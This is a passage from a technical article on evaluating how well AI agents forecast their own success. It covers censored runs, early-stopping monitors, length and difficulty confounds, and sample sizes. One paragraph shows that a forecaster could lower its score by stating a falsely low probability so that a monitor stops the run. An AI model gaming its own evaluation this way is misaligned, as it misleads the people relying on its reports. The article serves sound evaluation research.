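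Σ wₜ [ p_z S(cₜ, 1) + (1 − p_z) S(cₜ, 0) ], for t = 1 to z

Each forecast receives the average of the two scores it could have had, weighted by how likely each outcome was. In the example, p_z averages 0.3, so a forecast of 0.6 gets an expected Brier penalty of 0.3 × 0.16 + 0.7 × 0.36 = 0.30 on the censored runs. The 60 finished runs have a penalty of 0.21, so the average over all runs is 0.246, the same as if every run had finished.

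Honest forecasting is still the best strategy because p_z equals pₜ when averaged over all the ways a run can develop from step t. This guarantee applies only to the steps that took place. *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data* (2026) describes the same restriction for forecasts of how long something will last, where the Brier score can assess forecasts up to the cut-off but not beyond it.

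The difficulty is finding p_z. An evaluator can continue the run several times, as on HotpotQA, or train a model to predict p_z from runs with known outcomes. That model has to be separate from the forecaster under test, because otherwise the forecaster would be scored partly against its own predictions.

When neither is possible, Raghu and colleagues set p_z to zero and call the result a pessimistic approximation. Every censored run then counts as a failure, and the forecaster gets the best expected score by stating

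mₜ = P(the run finishes before the cut-off and succeeds | hₜ)

The probability of succeeding within the limit differs from the probability of success. In the example, the first is 0.45 and the true value of the second is 0.57. The difference of 0.12 is the share of runs that the limit cut off but that would have succeeded.

The pessimistic approximation treats cut-off runs as certain failures, which can make the penalty too low when forecasts are low. The recalibrated HotpotQA forecasts were mostly below 0.5, and their log penalty was 0.469 under the approximation, compared with 0.574 under the exact score. The agent's raw forecasts were much higher, so their approximate penalty was too high, at 1.925 compared with 1.287.

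### What the WebShop result measures

Raghu and colleagues applied the pessimistic score to WebShop. They excluded the 192 runs with unreadable output, which left 308. The step limit had cut off 145 of these (47%). Those runs lasted 30 steps, compared with an average of 9.9 for the finished ones. The agent's average confidence differed by less than 0.01 between the two groups, despite the difference in length.

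The recalibrated confidence had a log penalty of 0.816 on the 163 finished runs alone. Adding the 145 censored runs as failures lowered the penalty to 0.657, an improvement of 0.159 nats (95% interval 0.133 to 0.188). Raghu and colleagues stress that the improvement comes from the evaluation method and that the agent did no better.

It is also very weak evidence about the agent's confidence, because a constant forecast's score improved by 0.162 nats. The constant's two published scores are consistent with a forecast of 0.383, or 118 successes in 308 runs. This implies that 118 of the 163 finished runs succeeded and that the constant was computed by counting all 145 censored runs as failures. The recalibrated forecasts averaged 0.38, so the recalibration curve was probably fitted to the same labels. Forecasts near 0.38 score badly on the finished runs, 72% of which succeeded, and score better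 once the censored runs are added as failures.

The success rate on WebShop is 72% among finished runs, 38% if runs that reached the limit count as failures, and 24% if unreadable output also counts as failure. Raghu and colleagues continued only HotpotQA runs past the limit, so nobody knows how many of the 145 WebShop runs would have succeeded.

The treatment of censored runs can also change which forecast looks better. With weights that halve at every step, the agent's confidence scored 0.008 nats better than the constant on finished runs but 0.003 nats worse once the censored runs were included, both tiny differences. One of the token-probability signals, whose forecasts averaged 0.70, changed much more, with its log penalty rising by 2.07 nats.

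### When running out of steps is a failure

If a user pays for a fixed number of tokens, or needs the flight changed before check-in closes, an agent that reaches the limit before finishing has failed. The right forecast is then the probability of success within the limit, and the "pessimistic" score is exact.

*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) makes the same distinction for agents trained by trial and error. If the time limit is part of the task, the agent should know how much time remains. If the limit only interrupts training, the training method should estimate what the agent could still have achieved from where it stopped. This estimate plays the same role as p_z in the exact score.

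*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats limits as part of the task. Agents solving Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, fail if they use more than 2,500 tokens. But the researchers record each run without a limit and apply the cap afterwards, so the same recordings could be graded under other caps. However, an agent might behave differently under a real cap.

An agent may reach a limit even when it knows about it. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents had to turn their abilities into reusable programs that take few resources to run. They knew the token budget and had tools to track it, yet 21 of 60 runs reached it. Eight of those runs had not delivered the required file, but the other 13 had, so a run that reaches a limit may still have an outcome that a grader can assess.

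Other limits exist only to save money or time. In *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark of research workflows, raising the limit from 5 to 10 tool calls increased the success rate and sharply reduced the number of cut-off runs. Raising it to 15 added almost nothing, so the limit of 10 cut off few runs that would have succeeded with more calls. Terminal-Bench 4.0 gives every task eight hours, which frontier models rarely or never use up.

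A generous limit is the simplest remedy where the evaluator can afford it, but it doesn't work for every task. On cybersecurity tasks, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. If success keeps rising with the budget, "the probability of success" has a clear meaning only for a stated budget, and the forecaster and grader should use the same one.

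### When the forecast decides which runs stop

When a monitor stops unpromising runs, its own forecasts determine which runs are censored. In the earlier flight example, a correct forecast of 0.5 becomes 0.8 in half of the runs and 0.2 in the other half. If the monitor stops every run that falls to 0.2, the outcomes of half of the runs are never observed.

| Treatment of the stopped runs | Success rate after a first forecast of 0.5 | Signed gap of first forecast | AUROC of second forecast |
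|---|---|---|---|
| All runs continue | 50% | 0 | 0.80 |
| Drop them | 80% | −0.30 | 0.50 |
| Count them as failures | 40% | +0.10 | 0.92 |

The forecaster is perfect, but dropping the stopped runs makes its first forecast look far too low and its second forecast useless. Counting them as failures makes the second forecast look better than it is, because the monitor caused the failures it had predicted. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) proves that this can happen in medicine, where a model may still accurately separate good outcomes from bad ones after its introduction, even though decisions based on it harm patients.

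Begg and Greenes described the underlying problem in 1983 for diagnostic tests that doctors confirm only in selected patients, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the version closest to a monitor's situation, in which an outcome is visible only if the forecast reaches a threshold.

Recording the monitor's prediction as the outcome of a stopped run would hide the monitor's errors. In *Divergent Paths*, a monitor stopped runs once it was at least 90% sure of success or of failure. It stopped 45% of the τ²-bench runs and predicted 84% of those correctly, and it stopped 37% of the BFCL runs and predicted 90% of those correctly. If its predictions had been recorded as the outcomes, its measured accuracy on the stopped runs would have been 100% on both benchmarks.

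Raghu and colleagues point out that this kind of monitor violates their assumptions, because the timing of the stop now depends on how the run is going. If the monitor uses only the recorded history, the stop still adds no information beyond that history, and continuing the stopped runs would recover the correct labels. But there would be a new incentive to misreport the probability of success. Suppose that probability stays at 0.5 for ten equally weighted steps. Forecasting 0.5 at every step gives an expected Brier penalty of 0.25. Forecasting 0.2 at the first step triggers the stop, so only that step is scored, and the expected penalty is 0.1 × 0.34 = 0.034.

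Researchers avoid missing outcomes by testing monitors on runs that have already finished. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) used complete coding runs to set its monitor to stop about 5% of successful ones. Once a monitor is live, nobody learns whether the runs it stops would have succeeded, so its error rate can drift without anyone noticing.

A live system can keep measuring outcomes if it lets a random share of the flagged runs continue. The evaluator then weights each observed outcome by the inverse of its chance of being observed, a method that *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring* (2019) sets out for survival forecasts. If 50 of 100 flight runs fall to 0.2 and the monitor lets five of them continue at random, about one of the five will succeed. Each of the five counts ten times, so the one success counts as ten, and adding the 40 successes from the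 other 50 runs gives the true rate of 50%.

The weights must reflect how the stops were chosen. *Overcoming Dependent Censoring in the Evaluation of Survival Models* (2025) warns that the usual way of estimating them is biased when stopping depends on how a case was developing. A monitor's operator can avoid this bias by setting and recording each run's chance of continuing. Weighting doesn't help if that chance is zero, as it is for runs that cross a strict threshold or reach a fixed step limit. *How Efficient Is Your Agent?* (2026) uses a similar approach on a limited budget, continuing only some runs to calibrate upper bounds on how many interactions a task will take.

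## Separating foresight from trajectory length and task difficulty

A forecast can predict outcomes well without using any information about how the current run is going. Failing runs often last longer than successful ones, so a confidence score that falls with every step tends to be lower in failing runs. Tasks also differ in difficulty, so a forecaster that recognises a hard kind of task will correctly predict failure on most attempts before the agent has done anything. An evaluator has to remove both effects to find out whether a forecast contains foresight about the run itself.

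### How length alone predicts failure

In the earlier example, fifty runs succeed after ten steps each and fifty fail after thirty. If each step's score is the negative of its step number, so that earlier steps rank higher, the AUROC over all steps is 0.83. But at any one of the first ten steps, all hundred runs have the same score, so the AUROC is 0.5. The AUROC over all steps is higher only because it also compares the steps of successful runs with steps 11 to 30 of failed runs, which always have lower scores.

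The step count is still useful to a supervisor, who can correctly conclude at step 15 that the run will fail. But it requires no extra model calls or training, so a confidence method that needs either should have to predict failure better than the step count does.

Failing runs are longer in most of the data on coding agents. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that the failed runs of three agents were 12.6% to 82.5% longer than their successful ones. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compared 19 agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and found that every agent took longer when it failed, by 14% to 112%. The direction reversed when different agents were compared on the same task, with successful agents averaging 44.0 steps and failing agents 39.6. Hard tasks take every agent longer, which explains at least part of the first result. The more successful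 agents also tend to read more code before editing and run more tests, which adds steps. Each agent ran each task only once, so the study couldn't compare successful and failed runs by the same agent on the same task.

Step limits cause much of the extra length of failed runs. In *DetourBench* (2026), a test of how efficiently agents act, 95 of the 99 failed runs used up their whole budget. But some agents fail quickly. On the scientific coding tasks of *ScienceIDE* (2026), failed runs lasted 48.5 minutes on average for a Qwen model and only 7.7 minutes for a Claude Haiku model. Fan and colleagues found that failed runs were longer on three of their four task sets, all except BFCL. An evaluator therefore can't assume that length predicts failure in the same direction for every agent.

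### How difficulty alone predicts failure

Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard. It succeeds on 90% of the easy tasks and 10% of the hard ones, and its confidence only indicates which kind of task it has. AUROC compares a random success with a random failure, and each can come from an easy or a hard task, so there are four possible combinations.

| Success comes from | Failure comes from | Share of pairs | Credit |
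|---|---|---|---|
| an easy task | a hard task | 0.81 | 1 |
| an easy task | an easy task | 0.09 | ½ |
| a hard task | a hard task | 0.09 | ½ |
| a hard task | an easy task | 0.01 | 0 |

The pooled AUROC is 0.81 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0.90. Within any single task, the AUROC is 0.5 because every attempt receives the same confidence. Calibration measures and proper scores don't reveal this problem either. If the forecasts are 0.9 and 0.1, their ECE is zero and their Brier score is 0.09, far better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast. These forecasts are useful, but they would be the same before the agent took its first step.

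Pooled AUROC hides this because very few of its comparisons involve the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* splits it into two parts:

A_pooled = w · A_within + (1 − w) · A_across

where w is the share of success-failure pairs in which both runs are attempts at the same task by the same model. With 100 tasks of the kind above and ten attempts at each, only 900 of the 250,000 pairs come from the same task, so w is 0.36%. In the coding data that the study analysed, w was below 0.07%.

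The study then measured how well task difficulty alone predicts failure. It scored each run by the same model's failure rate on its other attempts at that task, using no information about the run itself. On 80,036 coding runs by three Llama models, this reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945. This is a ceiling rather than a practical method, because those other outcomes aren't available for a new task. A predictor that used only the issue text and repository name reached 0.598.

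On the same runs, the researchers trained predictors on the opening turns, using features such as message lengths, errors and repeated actions.

| Turns observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 | 79,929 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 | 77,951 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 | 63,657 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 | 35,554 |

Run-level information seems to build up over the turns, although fewer than half of the runs lasted twenty turns, so part of the rise may reflect which runs remained. It did not build up in 67,074 runs by Qwen3-Coder-480B, where the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 for the first twenty turns. The pooled AUROC for those runs was about 0.66, so the two predictors would look similar from the pooled figures alone.

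### Four comparisons

Hathidara proposes calculating AUROC in four ways, which differ only in the confidences they compare.

| Comparison | What it compares | What it holds fixed | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Any step of a successful run with any step of a failed run | Nothing | One run per task, with its outcome |
| Between tasks | The mean confidence on each task | Differences between attempts, by averaging them out | Several attempts per task |
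| Within a task | Steps of successful and failed attempts at the same task | Difficulty | Tasks with both successes and failures |
| Within a task, same step | The same attempts, at the same step number | Difficulty and step number | As above, with both kinds of attempt reaching that step |

The within-task figure is an average over the M tasks that have both outcomes:

A_within = (1/M) Σₛ P(confidence in a success at task s > confidence in a failure at task s)

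with ties counting one half, as usual. Each task counts equally here, whereas the study of coding runs weights tasks by their number of success-failure pairs. The two averages can differ when a few tasks have many more attempts than the rest.

The between-task comparison doesn't fully isolate difficulty. If an agent's confidence falls as a run gets longer, its mean confidence will be lower on tasks with long runs, even if it cannot recognise a hard task at the outset. Hathidara therefore also reports every comparison for the first three steps only, where step number alone has an AUROC of 0.50, and for the first step only. Every attempt at a task starts from the same observation, so a forecast at the first step can reflect only the task and the agent's first action.

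### What training added in Hathidara's experiments

Hathidara used these comparisons to examine a model trained to forecast its own success. At each step, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct stated a confidence from 0 to 100 that its current attempt would succeed. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model according to the Brier score of that confidence and other criteria, such as correct formatting.

In the offline experiments, the model trained on recorded trajectories and never acted on its own choices. The table gives pooled AUROCs for ALFWorld, WebShop and TextWorld, a set of text-adventure games.

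| Environment | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length only | Trained confidence after removing those two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.517 | 0.681 | 0.787 | 0.626 |
| TextWorld | 0.578 | 0.722 | 0.855 | 0.677 |
| WebShop | 0.462 | 0.850 | 0.799 | 0.811 |

Training clearly improved the forecasts, but a regression on the step number and the length of the model's output predicted success better in two of the three environments. The exception, WebShop, had only about 20 successes in the test data. The last column shows the result after subtracting the part of the confidence that those two features explain. It is well above the untrained model's 0.48 to 0.53, so the model learned something besides length, but that could be task difficulty because the data contained only one recording of each game.

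The online experiments allow a better test because the model attempted each ALFWorld task several times. Hathidara trained four versions of the model with slightly different rewards and tested them on 128 new tasks. These are the results for the first three steps.

| Comparison | AUROC, untrained | AUROC, four trained versions | Change on shared tasks | Significant changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
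| Pooled | 0.689 | 0.737 to 0.790 | +0.048 to +0.101 | 4 of 4 |
| Between tasks | 0.825 | 0.848 to 0.897 | +0.023 to +0.072 | 1 of 4 |
| Within a task | 0.606 | 0.585 to 0.661 | −0.092 to −0.026 | none |

The gain came from telling tasks apart. Even at the first step, before the agent had received any feedback, pooled AUROC rose from 0.562 to between 0.642 and 0.700, while within-task AUROC stayed at chance. Hathidara attributes this to the training method. When all attempts at a task end the same way, the reward pushes the stated confidence towards that outcome at every step, including the first.

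The within-task result rests on very little data. The untrained agent solved 38 of the 128 tasks at least once, and 20 of them only some of the time. Only those 20 can be used in a within-task comparison, because the agent always solved or always failed the other 108. Each change in the last row uses only the tasks that had both successes and failures before training and again after it, which left between 7 and 13 tasks. The upper ends of the 95% intervals are all about +0.06, so a large improvement looks unlikely, but a bootstrap over seven tasks is weak evidence against one. At matching step numbers, over whole runs, the changes ranged from −0.026 to +0.052, and none was significant.

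The untrained agent had some foresight about individual attempts. Its AUROC over whole runs was 0.633 (interval 0.565 to 0.715) when attempts at the same task were compared at the same step. Training didn't measurably add to this foresight.

Training also reduced ECE from 0.419 to between 0.053 and 0.115. Most of that reduction came from lower forecasts overall, as Hathidara acknowledges. Only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful runs, because those runs are short, and training lowered average confidence from 0.475 to between 0.08 and 0.16. After training, the Brier scores were 0.044 to 0.054, about what a constant forecast at the base rate would get. Over the first three steps, where about a fifth of the forecasts belonged to successful runs, the trained versions did somewhat better than a constant forecast.

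On TextWorld, within-task AUROC improved significantly, by 0.265 at the first step and 0.070 over the first three, but not over whole runs. This is the study's only evidence that training improved foresight about individual attempts, and it is weak. Over the first three steps, the agent's within-task AUROC was 0.476 before training and 0.506 after, so training mostly moved it from slightly below chance to chance. A control version, trained only to state its confidence in the right format, reached 0.517. On live WebShop, the agent succeeded in fewer than 2% of its attempts, and only two or three tasks had both successes and failures.

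Tasks with mixed outcomes are more common elsewhere. In *ScienceIDE*, 28% of model-task pairs had both a success and a failure in the first three attempts, and the share was 22% to 41% in the coding data described above. The share depends on the number of attempts as well as the tasks, since an agent with a 90% success rate will show both outcomes in only 27% of sets of three attempts.

### Confidence against a step count

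Repeated attempts are expensive, but any evaluator can check whether a forecast predicts success better than the step count does. Lin and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicts success from the current step number alone. On runs not used for fitting, they compared its predictions with the agents' stated probabilities of success.

| Agent and task | Forecast | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
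| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.209 | 0.300 | 0.533 |
| | Step count | 0.021 | 0.168 | 0.755 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | Stated | 0.650 | 0.595 | 0.293 |
| | Step count | 0.009 | 0.089 | 0.768 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | Stated | 0.125 | 0.251 | 0.591 |
| | Step count | 0.046 | 0.228 | 0.562 |

On ALFWorld, stated confidence did worse than the step-count regression on every measure for both models, and all six differences remained significant after correction for multiple tests. The comparison of ECE and Brier scores is a little unfair, because the regression was fitted to outcomes and the agents' forecasts were not. Recalibrating the forecasts on outcomes removed their disadvantage in ECE, but Qwen's Brier score fell only to 0.196, still clearly worse than the regression's. The product of the step confidences, which had ranked runs much better than the running forecast, did not beat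 the step count either.

On HotpotQA, the stated forecasts ranked runs slightly better than the step count but were worse as probabilities. Neither difference was significant after the correction, and the forecasts and step count were indistinguishable after recalibration. On the same questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs were so short and uniform that the step count had an AUROC of 0.495. The model's stated confidence ranked runs significantly better than the step count, but its probabilities were much worse.

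How well the step count predicts a run's outcome depends mostly on how much the runs vary in length. Two thirds of the Qwen runs on HotpotQA had exactly three steps. On ALFWorld, Qwen took 16.3 steps on average for the easiest type of task and succeeded 97% of the time, while the hardest type took 46.1 steps and succeeded 13.5% of the time. Length and difficulty therefore overlap as confounds, because a high step count in ALFWorld is partly a sign of a hard task.

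An agent's confidence can be useful even when the step count predicts success better. On ALFWorld, the confidence of Hathidara's untrained agent had a pooled AUROC of 0.740, against 0.817 for the step count, yet it could partly distinguish successful from failing attempts at the same task and step. Combining the two might therefore predict success better than either alone. To test this, an evaluator can fit one model on the step count and another on the step count plus the confidence, and compare their scores on new runs.

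### How the final length gives away the outcome

The baseline has to use the number of steps so far, because a run's final length is a strong clue to its outcome. On HotpotQA, Qwen succeeded in 77% of the runs that ended after three steps and 13% of those that reached the six-step limit. When Lin and colleagues added the final length to the step-count regression, its AUROC rose from 0.562 to 0.645 and its Brier score fell from 0.228 to 0.204.

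The leak was far worse on ALFWorld, where knowing the final length lowered the Brier score for Qwen's runs by 0.165, from 0.168. An ALFWorld run normally ends before step 50 only if the agent has completed the task, so anyone who knows the final length practically knows the outcome.

The same leak can occur less visibly when researchers test forecasts at a fraction of the finished run. In the example of ten-step successes and thirty-step failures, the halfway point is step 5 for successes and step 15 for failures. A forecaster that only counts the steps taken so far would separate the runs perfectly at "50% of the run", although the same count gives an AUROC of 0.5 at step 5 of a live run. Kaddour and colleagues chose their checkpoints this way, as did Li and colleagues. If failing runs were longer, this would have made the forecasts look better than they were, so it can't explain why confidence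 predicted outcomes so poorly halfway through research tasks.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* avoids the problem by setting its checkpoints at fixed numbers of turns. In its tests on the models' internal activations, it also excludes runs that were too long to process rather than truncating them, because the cutoff point would have depended on the final length.

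### Agreement between runs after controlling for difficulty

*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* reports that how much a model's actions vary across repeated runs of a question is related to its accuracy, even after controlling for difficulty. Four models each answered 200 HotpotQA questions ten times, and the study counted how many different sequences of actions each model used per question. Models answered correctly 82% to 87% of the time on questions where they used at most two sequences, and 41% to 65% where they used four or more.

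The study measured each question's difficulty by the average success rate of all four models. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was −0.49 for Gemini 3 Pro, −0.16 for GPT-5 and −0.16 for Llama 3.1 70B, all statistically significant. It was 0.01 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the study attributes to Claude's high accuracy leaving little variation to explain. Dividing the questions into easy, medium and hard gave similar results, except that on hard questions three of the four models did worse when they were consistent. That reversal came partly from the grader, which had rejected correct answers over details such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul", and it disappeared under a more lenient rule.

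This is good evidence that agreement reflects more than how hard a question is in general. But a question's average difficulty for four models differs from its difficulty for one of them. After controlling for the average, a question that is hard only for Gemini would still produce disagreement and errors in Gemini's runs. More importantly, all ten runs on a question share a single agreement value, so its within-task AUROC is 0.5 by construction. The signal that remains after the control is best understood as a measure of how hard a question is for a particular model. The study also didn't control for length, although questions with longer runs tended to have more distinct sequences (rank correlations of 0.50 to 0.74).

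### When recognising a hard task is enough

When choosing between tasks, a user doesn't need to know why a forecast is right. If an agent fails nine times in ten on a certain kind of task, a warning of failure is correct and useful whatever it is based on. Someone deciding which tasks to give to the agent, which to send to a stronger model or a person, or which finished results to check first needs to know where failure is likely, and that depends mostly on difficulty. The early confidence of Hathidara's untrained agent was already useful for such decisions. The agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts overall, but in 56% of those on the quarter of tasks where its early confidence was highest.

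Decisions about a run in progress are different. If an agent is at step 20 of a hard task from the worked example, which has a 10% success rate, a forecast based only on the task will be 0.1. A fresh attempt would have the same chance of success and would have to repeat the twenty steps, so restarting makes sense only if this attempt is going worse than usual. Handing the task to a person might still be sensible, but the same forecast would have justified doing that before the first step.

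Choosing between several attempts at one task also requires information about the individual attempts. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025), which weights a model's repeated answers by its confidence in each, points out that the weighting has no effect if every answer to a question gets the same confidence. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied maths and science questions. Certainty early in a response mostly reflected how hard the question was, so they used it to decide how many responses to generate. Certainty near the end better indicated whether that response was correct, so they used it to weight the votes. Nearly all of the benefit came from recognising difficulty, which reduced the number of generated tokens by 82% compared with always taking a majority vote over 256 responses. Accuracy rose slightly, from 78.7% to 79.5%.

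*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* made a similar comparison for agents by replaying recorded coding runs under a fixed token budget. Choosing tasks by difficulty, estimated from another model's results, solved more tasks than stopping runs that looked likely to fail. In simulations with monitors of varying quality, stopping runs early increased the number of solved tasks only once the monitor's within-task AUROC reached about 0.84 to 0.93. The early monitors the researchers tested scored between 0.50 and 0.55. However, the task-selection method had an advantage because it relied on each task's average token use across all the recordings, which would not be available for new tasks.

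That threshold applies when the only reason to stop a run is to save tokens for other attempts. A much weaker monitor could be worth having if it sometimes prevented an agent from making a bad change to a customer's booking, since one such mistake can cost far more than the run.

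## How many trajectories a calibration estimate needs

Hathidara's within-task comparisons used only 7 to 13 tasks. Many other results on agents' forecasts rest on similarly little data, which can be easy to miss when there are many forecasts. The number of independent outcomes behind the forecasts limits precision.

### Why a thousand scored steps are not a thousand data points

Because all steps of a run share one outcome, fifty runs of twenty steps provide fifty outcomes, not a thousand. If a forecaster always says 0.5 and half of the runs succeed, the 95% interval around the signed gap is ±0.14. Treating the steps as independent would give ±0.03.

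Resampling single steps instead of whole runs is a smaller mistake when runs are short. Lin and colleagues' HotpotQA runs averaged 3.2 steps. The interval around the pooled calibration error was about ±0.032 when they resampled whole runs and ±0.027 when they resampled single steps.

Repeated runs of one task also give overlapping information, because they share the task's difficulty. In the extreme case, an agent always solves half of its tasks and never solves the other half. Eight attempts at each of 50 tasks then give 400 outcomes, but the last seven attempts at each task add no information beyond the first.

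### Precision and power with independent runs

The calculation is simplest when every run is of a different task. If n runs receive about the same forecast and a share p of them succeed, the 95% interval is roughly

p ± 1.96 · √(p(1 − p) / n)

If a bin has thirty runs and half succeed, the estimated success rate is 0.5 ± 0.18. That is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a correct forecast of 0.5 from one that is off by 0.15.

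Someone planning a test also has to decide how small a gap it should detect. To find a gap of size δ in four tests out of five (80% power) at the usual 5% significance level, the evaluator needs about

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² · p(1 − p) / δ²

runs. For a gap of 0.05 near a success rate of 0.8, that is about 500. A gap of 0.10 takes about 125 runs, and a gap of 0.025 about 2,000. These figures apply to one group of similar forecasts, so checking ten bins separately to this standard takes ten times as many runs.

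A calibration gap of a given size takes fewer runs to detect when an agent is highly capable, but smaller gaps matter for such agents. Near a success rate of 0.95, fewer than 200 runs will reveal a gap of 0.05, but a forecaster with that gap expects 5% of runs to fail when 10% do. Detecting a failure rate of 6% instead of 5% takes close to 4,000 runs.

### The design effect of repeated runs

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the variance of a success rate measured on k tasks with m runs each:

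Var = v/k + q/(km)

Here v is the variance of the true success probability from task to task, and q is the average variance between runs of the same task. The correlation between two runs of one task is r = v/(v + q). Substituting r into the formula gives

Var = (v + q)/(km) · [1 + (m − 1)r]

The part before the bracket is the variance the estimate would have if all km runs were independent. The bracket is the *design effect*, the factor by which the required number of runs grows. With eight runs per task and r = 0.5, the design effect is 4.5, so the test that took about 500 independent runs now takes about 2,260, spread over about 280 tasks.

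Ignoring the design effect makes results look far too precise. Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each, drawing each task's success probability uniformly between 0 and 1. The standard error was 0.025 when they treated the 400 runs as independent and 0.073 when they accounted for the grouping of runs by task.

Four studies contain enough data to work out r for real agents. Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, measured it directly under the name intraclass correlation, running most models 64 times on each question. In *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026), a small coding model attempted 128 tasks eight times each, and variation within tasks made up 34% of the total variance, so r is about 0.66. Rupawalla reports how often two attempts at the same banking task both succeed, and r follows from

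r = (P(both succeed) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The value for SWE-bench Verified comes from the run-to-run variation described below.

| Agent and tasks | r | Eight runs of one task are worth |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7, multi-turn banking tasks | 0.12 | 4.4 independent runs |
| GPT-4o with search, hardest GAIA questions | 0.30 | 2.6 |
| Typical agent on SWE-bench Verified | about 0.5 | 1.8 |
| Small coding model, 128 coding tasks | 0.66 | 1.4 |
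| GPT-6.1 Sol, multi-turn banking tasks | 0.75 | 1.3 |
| GPT-5 with search, easiest GAIA questions | 0.77 | 1.2 |

The banking results show how much r matters. Sol and Grok each made 200 runs on the same 25 multi-turn tasks. Rupawalla's 95% interval for the full-pass rate is 25.5% to 59.5% for Sol and 27.5% to 45.5% for Grok. By the formula, Sol's 200 runs are equivalent to about 32 independent runs and Grok's to about 110, and these sample sizes reproduce both intervals almost exactly.

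More repeats would barely have improved the estimate for Sol. Mustahsan and colleagues ran GPT-5 with search 3,200 times across 50 questions from FRAMES, a test of retrieval and reasoning. It succeeded 77% of the time, but even with that many runs the interval around this rate was 69% to 86%. A formula in their paper that treats all runs as independent would have given ±1.5 points, though their published intervals are evidently wider.

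Mustahsan and colleagues describe a high r as good reliability, because the agent behaves consistently on each question. That consistency also makes repeats uninformative for estimating calibration. In addition, r is easy to overestimate from a few repeats. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, their estimate fell from 0.43 with two runs per question to 0.30 with 64. Their formula counts some of the noise between runs as a difference between questions, and this error shrinks only with more repeats.

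For a signed gap, the design effect depends on the correlation between forecast errors, c − y, rather than between outcomes. The two correlations are the same if the forecast is constant. A forecaster that recognises hard tasks has already accounted for much of what runs of the same task have in common, so its errors are less correlated and the true design effect is smaller than one calculated from outcomes. An evaluator with pilot data should therefore calculate r from the errors.

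### How much a score changes when nothing else does

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measured how much agents' scores vary between runs on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It tested three models, each with two agent frameworks and two temperature settings (temperature controls the randomness of a model's word choice). Each of the twelve combinations ran ten times on the whole benchmark, for 60,000 trajectories in total. Within each combination, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

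The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points. If every run had succeeded independently with the same probability of about one third, the standard deviation would have been 2.1 points. The difference implies that about half of the variance lies between tasks, which is why r is about 0.5 in the table. This estimate is rough because each standard deviation comes from only ten scores.

Variation of this size affects the signed gap. Qwen3-32B averaged 23.9% in one framework, with scores on individual passes ranging from 21.4% to 26.4%. A forecaster who always stated the average would have looked overconfident by 2.5 points on the lowest-scoring pass and underconfident by 2.5 points on the highest.

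Setting the temperature to zero did not make the scores repeatable. In one example, Qwen3-32B produced the same first 93 tokens in two zero-temperature runs. In one run it then searched a single file and eventually put its change in the wrong place, while in the other it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a two-point difference between agents takes about nine passes through the benchmark for each agent, and detecting a one-point difference takes about 36. With 500 tasks, that is 4,500 and 18,000 runs per agent. These numbers account only for the noise between runs of the same 500 tasks, not for uncertainty about how the agents would do on other tasks.

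### When to add tasks and when to add repeats

With a fixed budget of B = km runs, the variance becomes

Var = v/k + q/B

Only the first term depends on how the evaluator divides the runs among tasks, and it shrinks as the number of tasks grows. The most precise plan is therefore to use as many tasks as possible, as Mustahsan and colleagues point out. With r = 0.5 and a success rate of 50%, 400 runs give a 95% interval of ±0.22 with 10 tasks, ±0.08 with 100, and ±0.05 if every run has its own task.

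However many times an evaluator repeats k tasks, the results are never worth more than k/r independent runs. At r = 0.5, the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench can count for at most 100 independent runs. Near a success rate of 0.8, that is enough to detect a gap of about 0.11 with 80% power, but no number of repeats would be enough to detect a gap of 0.05 with the same power.

Repeats become more attractive when new tasks are expensive to prepare. If preparing one costs as much as A runs, the variance for a given budget is lowest at

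m = √(A(1 − r)/r)

runs per task. With r = 0.5 and a task that costs as much as 16 runs, this gives four runs per task.

All of this assumes that the evaluator is using the benchmark as a sample to learn about a wider population of tasks. Milletarì and Kundu distinguish this from estimating performance on the benchmark itself. For the benchmark alone, the tasks are fixed, v/k drops out, and more repeats can make the estimate as precise as the evaluator likes. An evaluator who has used every available task can still reduce q/B by adding repeats, but the uncertainty about other tasks remains.

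Comparisons within a task require repeated runs regardless of the budget, and even eight runs per task may leave few usable tasks. The small coding model failed 83 of its 128 tasks in all eight runs and solved 10 in all eight. A within-task AUROC requires both successes and failures, so it could use only the other 35 tasks.

### Why a perfect forecaster has a calibration error above zero

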